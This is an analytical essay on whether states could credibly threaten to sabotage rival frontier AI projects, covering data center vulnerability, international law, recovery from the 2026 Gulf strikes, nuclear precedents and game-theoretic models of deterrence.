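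**Data centers in third countries.** In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings warns that such sites expose American AI to foreign law, political pressure from the host and physical attack, and that the United States might take on new commitments to defend them. The Brookings paper sets the scope for a longer project and does not yet estimate how likely these dangers are.

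The host country's control over a site gives a threatening state a milder option than an attack. China could press the Emirates to cut the electricity or withhold a permit, leaving the decision to a government that shares other interests with Beijing. Brookings fears this kind of leverage in a diplomatic dispute.

Leaders might think an attack on the site safer because it would avoid American soil. But it would also be an attack on the host country, which may have had no say in the research. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that strikes on cloud infrastructure in neutral states could spread a conflict well beyond its original borders. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* interprets the Gulf strikes as an attempt to restore deterrence partly by hurting America's partners. The immediate result was further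 escalation, with American and Israeli forces reportedly bombing at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5, according to Lawfare.

**Allied chip suppliers.** Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Production of the most advanced chips is concentrated in Taiwan, where an attack on a factory would be hard to distinguish from the start of a war over the island. An attack would also hurt buyers of advanced chips, including companies with no connection to frontier AI, and punish the supplier for the rival's actions, which the supplier might be unable to stop.

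Withholding supplies is less dangerous than destroying factories. Schelling gives the example of French troops who occupied part of northern Italy in 1945 against Allied plans. President Truman withheld supplies from the French army until it withdrew. The pressure grew gradually and never gave France an obvious occasion to fight. China could similarly deny materials to chipmakers, but this would work slowly and would still affect all their customers.

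**Individual researchers.** An attack on one scientist would leave every data center running, so it is literally the narrowest option. It is also among the hardest to justify, because researchers can seldom stop a project by themselves, and killing civilians in peacetime could provoke retaliation out of proportion to any delay it caused. Hendrycks and colleagues include extorted insiders among the possible means of covert sabotage, but their escalation ladder does not include killing researchers. They also observe that an American superintelligence project would have to employ many Chinese nationals. Beijing could find these people easier to pressure, and Washington could come to suspect all of them, including those who had done nothing.

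Travel bans or better job offers would do much less harm. UNIDIR points out that even in wartime, civilian technicians are protected from attack unless they directly participate in hostilities. The law is unsettled on whether running a data center that serves both civilians and the military could count as direct participation.

### What the law permits

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits states from threatening force as well as using it. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that if a use of force would be illegal, so is a declared readiness to use it. A public threat to bomb a rival's data centers therefore needs a legal basis even if the bombing never happens.

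The usual basis would be self-defence, which Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers read this literally. Others accept anticipatory self-defence against an imminent attack, and cite the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces destroyed a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state Daniel Webster later demanded proof of a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time for deliberation. The United States claimed a wider right in its 2002 National Security Strategy, which allowed for action even if the time and place of an enemy's attack remained uncertain. Many states reject that claim. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a future weapon, the Security Council condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter.

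A training run hardly meets Webster's test for imminence. The state making the threat could argue that imminence should depend on its last chance to act, since a rival's finished superintelligence might disarm it overnight. Some lawyers accept a last-chance version of the rule, but they also look for evidence that the other side has decided to attack, not just that it could. A company that trains a model to sell better software hasn't shown that intention.

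Covert sabotage is harder to classify. Many governments judge a cyber operation by its scale and effects, so one that spoiled a training run without physical damage might not count as force. It could still be illegal interference in another state's affairs. If a state breaks its international obligations, the law allows some countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal, provided they involve no force. But no treaty currently forbids developing superintelligence. If two governments agreed on limits and one broke them, the other would have a much better legal case for a non-violent response.

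A missile strike would probably begin an armed conflict, and the laws of war, which bind aggressor and victim equally, would then govern each attack. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives. According to Just Security, an object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. The contribution can come from the object's current or intended use, but it cannot be speculative. In cases of doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the object as civilian. A data center does not become a lawful target just because it was used to train a military model in the past.

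Lawyers disagree about how this applies to the Gulf strikes. Scholars told The Intercept (2026) that a cloud that a military runs on can become a lawful target. The researcher Vincent Boulanin said in Euronews (2026) that the Amazon site was very likely purely civilian and the strike therefore unlawful. Just Security found no public evidence that any military was using the sites, and noted that American rules generally keep government data inside the United States or on military premises.

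The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. For a data center shared by military and civilian users, the outcome depends largely on whether damage to civilian servers counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building with some military use as entirely a military objective, so they do not count damage to the civilian servers inside, although they do count injury to people. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count damage to the servers and require the attacker to consider less destructive means, such as a cyber operation against only the military part.

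Under these rules, whether a site is a lawful target does not depend on how much it contributes to the danger the threat is meant to address. In wartime, a data center that plans air strikes is a lawful target even if it trains nothing. A private laboratory that has automated all its research but has no military customer may be a civilian object, although it is much closer to what Hendrycks and his co-authors fear.

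### Coercion and self-defence

The dispute over whether threats of sabotage are legitimate is not only a legal one. Rehman and his RAND colleagues Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr call such threats "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja call them self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja go as far as arguing that a bid for total dominance could be considered an act of war, to which sabotage can be a proportionate response.

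Both sides of the dispute over coercion can be right, because a threat can be coercive and defensive at once. Schelling used "coercion" for threats meant to deter as well as threats meant to compel. The charge that the threats are unilateral is more damaging. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that the project is a bid for total power, but the threatening state would make that judgement alone, about a rival it already distrusts. Washington could use the same argument against a Chinese project that Beijing regarded as purely defensive.

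The case for a threat is stronger against a government that refuses inspections and agreed limits while its laboratories automate their research, because the threatening state can then say that it offered an alternative. The case also depends on what the state threatens to attack. Disabling one research cluster might be a proportionate response, but it would be much harder to call shutting down a country's banks proportionate.

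## Whether sabotage would stop an AI project

Even precisely targeted sabotage will achieve little if the project is running again a month later. An AI project needs chips, power and cooling, trained models, and people who know how to build better ones. An attacker could disable some of these for years but could do little damage to others.

### Data centers and chips

Data centers are the easiest part of a project to find. The research group Epoch AI compiles *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) from satellite images, permits and company statements. It lists the Anthropic and Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November. The campus's computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 that the city of San Diego uses. Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows at 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at 824. About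 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so the order may be wrong. The largest planned site, a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

An attacker would not have to reach the chips because, as Brookings points out, the loss of cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Data centers typically have backup generators and batteries, as the Modern War Institute at West Point notes, so cutting the public power supply might interrupt a project only briefly. Damage to on-site equipment lasts longer because replacements have to be made and installed.

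One campus can hold a large share of a company's compute but only a small share of the world's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) counts compute in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of them. New Carlisle had about 500,000, and Anthropic had a million or more in total. If the campus had been destroyed, Anthropic could have lost up to half its compute, and the world about 3%.

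Washington could replace computing power lost to sabotage by taking chips from other users. By outside estimates, about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025 went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements, and a government that believed it was in a race for survival could redirect that compute. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that demand for AI compute exceeds supply, so there is little idle capacity to draw on and other users would have to go without.

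New chips could also replace the lost ones quickly as long as the factories kept working. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Suppose a country's stock is growing at that rate and an attack destroys a share *x* of it. If deliveries continue as planned, the time to get back to the old level, in years, is

ln(1 + *x*) / ln 3

That comes to about four and a half months after a loss of half the chips, and seven months after a loss of 90%. The calculation assumes that there are data centers to house the new chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a country that lost most of its buildings would probably wait longer for new ones than for chips. It could rebuild faster where the grid connection survived.

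China's data centers appear to be much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest by that measure. If other Chinese sites are of similar size, a project would need about fourteen of them to match Colossus 2, and an American attacker would have many more places to hit.

Chip production is far more concentrated, mostly in Taiwan, but sabotaging the factories would leave existing chips running. If a rival's compute would otherwise triple in a year, a year without deliveries would leave it with a third of what it expected, a serious loss for a project that depends on growth. But a project that already had enough chips for an intelligence recursion could continue. China also has some influence over how fast American companies could rebuild, because they depend on certain Chinese-made data center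 components. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, treats this dependence as a chokepoint.

### Models and knowledge

A trained model is a file that can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up two terabytes at two bytes each and fits on a portable drive. Its owner can keep copies in several cities, so a missile that destroys the data center may not destroy the model. Stealing the file also leaves the original in place. One defender of MAIM has argued that theft is still a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. That makes sense for a state that mainly fears falling behind, but theft doesn't stop the rival's project, and if the model is dangerous, a second country now has it.

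Partly trained models survive too, because developers save copies, called checkpoints, during training. MIRI points out that developers can return to the last good checkpoint after an attack. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* warns that even a slight disruption can have long-term consequences for training. An interruption can waste a lot of expensive time, but if the checkpoints are sound, the project loses only the work done since the damage began and the time needed for repairs.

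Repeated sabotage would add up. Suppose an attacker succeeds once every *T* days and each success costs the project *d* days, including the time it takes to notice the damage. The project then advances at

1 − *d*/*T*

of its normal speed. An attack every 30 days that costs five days each time slows the project by about 17%. To stop it altogether, the attacker would have to cost it a month every month, while its engineers searched for the way in.

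Sabotage that nobody notices might be more effective. Hendrycks and colleagues describe hackers who quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Training results are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, so a poor result might not raise suspicion. MIRI replies that developers track a model's performance closely during training and would plausibly notice before the end. Both may be right, because engineers could attribute a slightly worse model to bad luck but would look for the cause of a ruined one.

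The staff's knowledge is even harder to destroy. Several American companies employ people who could build a frontier model, and bombing one company's servers would leave all of those people able to start again.

If AI research were automated, much of a project's expertise would be in its models, which it can copy, so removing people would achieve even less. But automated researchers need chips to run, so a project that lost half its compute would lose half its experiments and half of the workforce that designs them. This makes compute the best target once a recursion has begun, which is where Hendrycks would draw the red line.

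### The data centers that Iran hit

The 2026 war with Iran provided the first good evidence of how data centers recover from bombing. Fortune (2026) reports that Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites on March 1 damaged the buildings and their power supply, and that water from the fire suppression systems did further damage. In Bahrain, a drone that landed near a site damaged it. Amazon lost two of its three Emirati zones, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. About a month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. Iran did not carry out its threat against the Stargate site in the Emirates, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*.

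At the end of April Amazon still could not support customers' applications in either country, and Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that full recovery could take nearly half a year. In mid-September the company said it could not restore the data and services held only in one of the Emirati zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the Bahrain operation was effectively offline, and Amazon promised only a further update in the coming months. But most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

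A few cheap drones closed several Amazon buildings for more than six months, but most of the work continued elsewhere. Both sides of the debate can cite this case. A government project would probably make repairs faster, since Amazon was working in a war zone and could serve its customers from other places. But a government project would also be harder to move than ordinary cloud customers. A bank needs a modest number of servers, whereas a project that loses several hundred thousand advanced chips can't resume at the same scale without displacing many other users.

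### Burying a project or spreading it out

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could not protect a frontier AI project. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Brian Levine, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that operators can do very little to protect a site from an F-16. Brookings doubts that available defences, such as stronger walls, drone jammers and air defences, would reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones or protect the power infrastructure a site depends on.

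Better security against spies and saboteurs may be hard to add to AI datacenters later. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an investigation by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Its co-founder Edouard Harris warned that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because their owners would be unable to make them secure enough.

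The obvious alternative is to build underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building a standard data center, adding several years, and would raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. They don't show how they arrived at these figures. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be difficult, and expanding it tenfold later would be prohibitively difficult. Rivals would also have years to sabotage the construction, and the finished site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

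The delay is the stronger part of this argument. The computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Suppose an ordinary site takes two years to build and an underground one takes six. If growth continued at the same pace through the four extra years, the largest site's capacity would double almost seven times, and the underground site would open with less than a hundredth of the capacity of the leading sites above ground. Growth that fast may well be impossible to sustain, but even three doublings would leave the underground site with an eighth of the largest site's capacity.

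Cost is less of an obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 will cost $58 billion at its planned size, and the Carnegie Endowment expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance could find several hundred billion dollars. Even the Emirates, which don't expect such dominance, are considering underground data centers after the Iranian strikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

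Dispersing data centres would be faster than burying them. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expect developers to move training to other sites after an attack and to depend less on any single site as distributed computing improves. An attacker would then struggle to reach every site. MIRI notes that the hardware may be of several kinds and belong to several organisations, so a cyberweapon that works in one place may fail in another. Operators who saw it spreading could turn off the power. Missile strikes would also become harder, because each additional site would need its own attack.

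Dispersal slows large training runs, because the chips constantly exchange data and long distances delay the exchange. It hinders automated research less. Thousands of AI researchers can work on separate experiments and share their results, much as human teams do, so they don't all have to run in one building. If an attacker waits for the recursion, compute may therefore matter more than ever but be easier to spread out. A state could prepare by reserving capacity in many commercial data centers before its project crossed any red line.

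One defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, suggests that states could keep their projects vulnerable to sabotage by agreeing to centralise their compute. The defender concedes a good deal here, because the vulnerability would then depend on the cooperation of the state under threat.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that rivals could sabotage a well-resourced project by milder methods. If they are right, a state would be left with only the threat of missiles, without the milder options it could use more safely.

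### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Nobody has tried to stop a frontier AI project by force, but states have attacked nuclear programmes several times. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on June 7, 1981, before the reactor began operating, and Iraq never rebuilt it. Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Sceptics reply that French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to divert material from the reactor to a bomb.

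After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a secret programme to enrich uranium. By a widely repeated estimate, Iraq's nuclear workforce grew from about 400 scientists and technicians to 7,000. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has worked with Iraqi records and interviewed the scientists, concludes that the attack led Iraq to start a weapons programme but forced it onto a slower technical route. The delay can't be reliably estimated because nobody knows whether Iraq would have used the reactor to make a bomb. The secret programme ended only after the Gulf War of 1991. During the war, coalition bombers missed much of it because their intelligence services did not know where it was.

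Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, is the closest precedent for covert sabotage of an AI project. In 2009 and 2010 it damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. MIRI estimates that it damaged about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. That estimate is consistent with the records of international inspectors, who saw Iran remove about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

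American officials later estimated that the Stuxnet worm delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Other analysts think the delay was much shorter, because Iran quickly replaced the broken centrifuges and its Natanz plant produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. The count of broken centrifuges is solid evidence, but the estimate of the delay is much weaker because it depends on how fast the plant would have grown without the worm.

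In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and, by its own account, killed at least fourteen nuclear scientists. The United States then dropped fourteen of its largest bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. The CIA's director soon said the delay would last years, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

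Some of this disagreement is about what to measure, because getting a few centrifuges running takes much less time than rebuilding an industry. The inspectors also lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had already enriched most of the way to weapons grade. If that stock survived, Iran could resume enrichment from an advanced stage, much as an AI developer could resume training from a saved checkpoint.

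The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, eight months after the first strikes. The war had wider aims than stopping a bomb, and the Modern War Institute describes the opening attack as aimed at Iran's military and senior leaders. The renewed attack therefore does not prove that the 2025 strikes failed, though they clearly had not ended the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. As with the 2025 strikes, any further delay to the programme is hard to estimate because it depends on how much uranium and expertise survived.

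AI projects differ from these programmes in ways that help the attacker. Iran could make its own centrifuges and hide them in a mountain, whereas frontier developers depend on a few chipmakers and need far more electricity. Delays also matter more in AI. A nuclear bomb built two years late works as well as one built on time, but a two-year delay to an AI project is more than three times the seven-month lead that pimpale credits to the United States.

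Other differences help the defender. An AI developer can send a copy of its trained model across the country in minutes, which isn't possible with a centrifuge plant or enriched uranium. Israel also attacked opponents with weak air defences and no nuclear weapons, so its success at Osirak is little evidence of whether China could destroy a data center in Indiana.

### Delay and denial

Given this evidence, a determined attacker could probably delay a frontier AI project, perhaps by a year or more. Denial would require the project to fail. MIRI thinks sabotage would not achieve that and doubts that delay alone would deter a state that hoped for world dominance. But whether a delay is long enough also depends on what the threatening state wants to do with the time.

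Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and automation makes research ten times faster. Two months into its recursion, the leader has made progress that would ordinarily take 20 months, while the follower is still five months from starting its own. Sabotage then stops the leader completely. If the follower starts a recursion, it needs five months to reach the starting point and two more to match the leader's progress, so a seven-month delay is enough for it to catch up. If it refuses to start one, perhaps because it fears losing control of the system, it needs 25 months at the ordinary pace to catch up.

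American officials claimed that Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes caused delays of one to two years. A delay that long would give a follower enough time to catch up if it joined the race and ran its own recursion, but not if it tried to catch up without one. A follower with far fewer chips would need more than seven months, because its recursion would run more slowly. This is a problem for a scheme meant to keep everyone from racing to superintelligence, since sabotage is most likely to succeed when the saboteur intends to race too.

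A state could instead use the time to negotiate, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope, but negotiations can be slow. Iran and six world powers reached their nuclear agreement in July 2015, about five years after the discovery of Stuxnet. Even the longest estimate of the delay the worm caused is less than half that time. A threatening state would probably have to attack several times to hold a rival back for that long.

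Each attack would have to do more than the one before. After the first, the threatened state would spread its chips more widely, and its researchers could look for methods that need less compute. If AI software kept doubling in efficiency about every six months, as Sytsma's model assumes, after a two-year delay the project could match its old results with a sixteenth of the computing power. Progress would probably be slower, because researchers who have lost their data centers can run fewer experiments. But even at half the pace, a quarter of the original chips would be enough, so the attacker would have to find and destroy more than three-quarters of them just to stop the project from matching its old results.

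## What makes the threat credible

Sabotage that only delays an AI project can still deter a government from starting one, if the government expects the attack and would lose enough from it. Whether it expects the attack depends on how able and willing it thinks its rival is to carry it out. China has missiles that can reach a data center in Indiana, so the doubt about a missile threat is almost entirely about whether China would fire them. A threat to corrupt a training run raises doubt mostly about China's ability. States hack each other constantly and few Americans would be surprised if China tried, but the engineers might expect to repair whatever damage the hackers did.

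### A test in two steps

A government that is thinking of defying a threat can put itself in the other side's position and ask whether an attack would be worth its price. The threatening state will attack if

*s* × *d* × *D* > *c* + *e* × *W*

- *s* is the chance that the project brings its owner dominance if nobody interferes
- *d* is the share of that chance that the attack removes
- *D* is the threatening state's loss if the rival dominates
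- *c* is the cost of attacking
- *e* is the chance that the attack leads to war
- *W* is the threatening state's loss from such a war.

The left side is the expected harm the attack averts, and the right side is the expected harm it causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *s* is 0.5, *d* is 0.6, *D* is 100, *c* is 5 and *W* is 1,000. The attack then averts an expected loss of 30. It causes an expected loss of 25 if the chance of war is 2%, which makes it worth carrying out, but 35 if the chance is 3%, which does not. No intelligence service can tell a 2% chance of war from a 3% chance, so two well-informed analysts could reach opposite conclusions about whether the threat is real.

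The second step is the threatened state's own decision. Let *G* be its gain from dominance and *K* its loss from the attack, over and above the reduced chance of success, with holding back counted as zero. Defiance is worth *sG* if no attack comes and *s*(1 − *d*)*G* − *K* if one does. The threatened state therefore holds back if it puts the chance of an attack above

*sG* / (*sGd* + *K*)

With *G* at 100 and *K* at 40, that comes to 50/70, or about 71%, so the threat works only if the threatened state thinks the attack is considerably more likely than not. With *K* at 5, the result is 50/35, which is more than 1, so even certainty of an attack would not deter the state. The project would still be worth 20 after the attack, which is more than the loss of 5.

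Each government uses its own estimates, and they may differ widely. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's approach to AI will lead to superintelligence. If China's leaders put *s* at 0.2, an attack would avert a loss of only 12, and they would attack only if they thought the chance of war was below 0.7%. The threshold is also low for a project at an early stage, because success is still unlikely. If Chinese leaders expected to copy American advances quickly, they would have less to fear, so *D* would be lower too.

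The threatened state can influence *e*. Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem with the scheme, because a state that threatens sabotage can itself be deterred. They read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. In the example, such a policy would make the sabotage threat empty if it raised the perceived chance of war by just one percentage point. A war already in progress would make the threat more credible. If the two countries were fighting over Taiwan, Delaney observes, attacks on AI sites on American soil would seem less outlandish, and they would add less to the danger both sides already faced.

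### Selten's test

The first comparison applies an idea that, according to Econlib, the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965 under the name "subgame perfection". Mäler explained in *Award ceremony speech*, when Selten shared the 1994 Nobel Prize in economics, that a threat is empty if carrying it out would not be in the threatener's interest when the occasion arose. Governments sometimes believe threats that fail this test, but a threat that passes has a great advantage because nobody has to wonder whether the state would carry out a threat it had come to regret.

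It has always been hard to show that nuclear retaliation passes Selten's test, because once a country has lost its cities, firing back saves none of them. Sabotage of an AI project passes more easily, because the harm has not yet happened and the sabotage can prevent some of it. Wildeford and Delaney are right that sabotage is much less certain to succeed than a nuclear strike, but a state has a better reason to carry it out.

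That reason lasts only for a limited time. Early in a project, *s* may be too low to justify the risk of war, and after the rival has its superintelligence, *d* may be close to zero. A rival that knew this might hope to get through the dangerous middle stage quickly, or to keep the other side unsure of when that stage had begun.

### Whether the threatened loss is large enough

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, critics at RAND who call threats of sabotage coercive, doubt that even a believable threat would deter. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that halting AI development would have "essentially the same costs" as suffering the attack, since the state loses its programme either way. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr later proposed mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to such threats.

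In the two-step test, this objection means that *K* is zero, so the required belief is 1/*d*, which no probability can exceed. The state then risks nothing by trying, like a shoplifter whose only penalty is having to put the goods back. If there is any chance that the attack won't come or won't work, the state does better to go ahead.

In his MIRI essay, Abecassis doubts that delay alone would deter a rival and concludes that the threatening state would have to add punishment, such as attacks on assets unrelated to AI. Punishment does raise *K*, but under Selten's test a threat to punish is harder to believe than a threat to damage the project. Blacking out a city would not reduce the project's chance of success, so the left side of the first comparison is zero. The attack would make sense only if it frightened the rival into stopping after the threat had failed to, and it would probably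 carry a higher risk of war than damage confined to a laboratory.

Abecassis also argues that the threat might work better than calculated, because governments are often averse to risk. A high chance of losing an enormous investment might put them off a gamble that looks favourable on average. Suppose cautious leaders treat an uncertain gain of 100 as though it were 60. With *K* at 40, the belief needed to deter them falls from 71% to 52%. With *K* at 5, even a certain attack would not deter them. But leaders may be less cautious than usual if they think the alternative is subjugation. Abecassis adds that because private firms do the research, a government may let them carry on for fear that interfering would spoil its chance of winning. The research would then continue without any government decision, and halting it would mean stopping some of the country's most valuable companies.

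The objection is strongest when the threat covers a country's whole AI programme. If the threat covers only fully automated research, a state that complies keeps its data centers and the income from them, both of which it may lose by defying the threat. A narrow red line therefore makes *K* larger without any extra destruction, though *K* may still be too small. If dominance is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the project is worth 200 after the attack, and *K* must exceed 200.

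Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful without stopping a rival, partly because it can steer the rival towards safer methods. The two-step test supports this. Suppose an intelligence recursion has a 50% chance of bringing dominance, while a slower method, with people checking each stage, has a 30% chance. Leaders who count only the damage to their project, with *K* at 5, value the recursion at 15 if they are certain of an attack, and the slower method at 30 if nobody attacks it. They will choose the slower method, but a threat of this size could not make them give up altogether.

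The threatening state also has reason to leave the slower method alone. At a 2% chance of war, it expects to lose 25 by attacking. Attacking the recursion would prevent an expected loss of 30, but attacking the slower project would prevent a loss of only 18. The state's expected loss to a dominant rival falls from 50 to 30, but there is still a 30% chance of the outcome the threat was meant to prevent.

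Hendrycks and Khoja also expect protection to slow the rival and prove its intentions. The cost probably would slow the rival, but protection is less convincing as proof, since a company that fears thieves will buy much of the same protection as a government preparing a bid for dominance. Refusing all inspection while automating research would be better evidence.

### Leaving something to chance

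So far *K* has included only damage to the project. A war would hurt the threatened state too, and Schelling thought that this shared danger could make a limited threat much more powerful. In a later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes "the threat that leaves something to chance". Normally a state has to threaten that it will act, because saying only that it may act admits that it may not. The exception is a situation that could escalate whatever either government wants. Neither side would choose all-out war, but a false alarm, a panicking commander or a misread signal could start one, and the danger rises with the tension. An opponent that doubts a state would deliberately start a nuclear war may still believe there is a one-in-twenty chance of one starting by accident.

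If a war would also cost the threatened state 1,000, a 2% chance of war adds 20 to its loss from the attack, raising *K* from 5 to 25. Without this risk the threat could not deter at all, but with it the threat works if the threatened state is at least 91% sure of the attack. The chance of war has to be between 1.5% and 2.5%, because below that range even a certain attack would not hurt the threatened state enough, and above it the threatening state would not attack.

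These limits depend heavily on how well the sabotage works. If the attack removed only 30% of the project's chance of success instead of 60%, the threatened state would hold back only if the chance of war was above 3%, but the threatening state would attack only if it was below 1%, so no level of risk would satisfy both conditions. Raising the stakes moves the workable range to much higher risks of war. If the winner gains 1,000 from dominance and the loser loses 1,000, the threat of a 60% effective attack deters only when the chance of war is between 19.5% and 29.5%. Two governments that fully believed in a decisive advantage might have to accept a risk of that size for the threat to work.

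Schelling had a further reason to keep the risk low, which is that threats sometimes fail for reasons that have nothing to do with their size. The threatening state may have misjudged what its opponent wants, or the message may not get through, or the opponent may already have committed itself and be unable to stop. All of these could happen with an AI project, and a government might also find that it could not restrain its own companies. Let *f* be the chance of such a failure. Count the opponent's gain from unpunished defiance as 1 and its loss in a disaster as *X*. For the threatening state, count success as 1 and its loss in a disaster as *Y*. The threatened risk of disaster, *r*, should then satisfy

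1/(1 + *X*) < *r* < (1 − *f*)/(*fY*)

If *X* and *Y* are both 99 and *f* is 20%, the risk should be between 1% and about 4%. Threatening certain disaster would deter the same opponents, but the disaster would happen one time in five, which would leave the threatening state much worse off than making no threat. If *f* is 50%, the range almost disappears.

A threat can also be carried out by mistake. Schelling compares it to a watchdog that bites trespassers but occasionally bites someone who isn't trespassing. In the same example, with *f* left out, if an opponent that complies still runs half the risk of one that doesn't, the upper limit is 2%. A state that put its cyber forces on alert whenever a rival opened a large data center would risk attacking a rival that had complied.

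The threat works only if the danger is real. A government cannot create that danger by announcing that the chance of war has risen from 2% to 7% overnight. It has to act in ways that make everyone a little less sure of keeping control, such as openly attacking a data center's power supply while both countries' forces are on alert. Covert sabotage is the safest way to attack, but it adds the least to the threat because it creates little shared danger as long as the victim takes it for an accident.

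Schelling noted that a threat of this kind can remain credible even after a rival ignores it and nothing happens. Someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has not learned that the game is safe. If an American company automated its research during a crisis with China and no war followed, American officials would still have little reason to think the next crisis less dangerous. The threat may also exist without anyone making it, since an alarming AI project could raise tension by itself.

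### Tying hands and sinking costs

Leaders can also make a threat more believable by what they do beforehand. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four techniques: binding oneself irrevocably, staking something one would lose by backing down, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and seeming or being irrational. A state could bind itself by setting up an attack that started automatically when its sensors detected a recursion, but this would be reckless because detection is so unreliable. An apparently irrational leader is also hard to bargain with, because an opponent has little reason to trust that complying will make the leader hold back.

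It is more practical for a state to put up something it will lose if it backs down. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands when they create a penalty they will face only if they back down, usually anger at home, which political scientists call audience costs. They sink costs when they incur them at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops.

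Tied hands can lead a state to attack when it otherwise wouldn't. At a 3% chance of war, the threatening state in the earlier example would lose 35 by attacking and avert a loss of 30, so it would rather not attack. If its leaders had publicly promised to act, and would lose more than 5 by breaking the promise, they would attack. The promise makes the threat believable because backing down becomes worse for them than attacking, even when the alarm is false.

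Sunk costs make a threat credible by showing how much a state stands to lose if its rival dominates. Suppose a successful threat would remove a 50% chance of that happening. The threat is worth 50 to a government that would lose 100 under a dominant rival, but only 10 to one that would lose 20. Only the first would spend 15 to make its threat believed, so an observer who sees the spending can tell which government it is dealing with.

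In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon admitted that real leaders sometimes bluff and that the model does not explain why. The model therefore supports taking threats more seriously when they are costly, but it does not guarantee that a costly threat is sincere.

Neither signal fits AI perfectly. Audience costs depend on the public caring, and voters who have never heard of an intelligence recursion may be relieved if their president doesn't carry out a threat to go to war over one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) questions whether ordinary audience costs are large enough to hold a state to a promise of restraint once it has a decisive advantage, because it would gain so much by breaking the promise. A smaller audience cost can make a threat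 credible, since it only has to exceed the amount by which attacking looks worse than not attacking, which was 5 in the example, rather than the gains from world dominance. It also applies before any state has gained a decisive advantage.

Patell and Guest raise another difficulty, which affects threats as much as promises. A signal shows what the present leaders want, but leaders change their minds or lose office. A president who draws a red line in 2026 may have left office by the time a rival reaches it, and a successor would face milder consequences for breaking a predecessor's promise.

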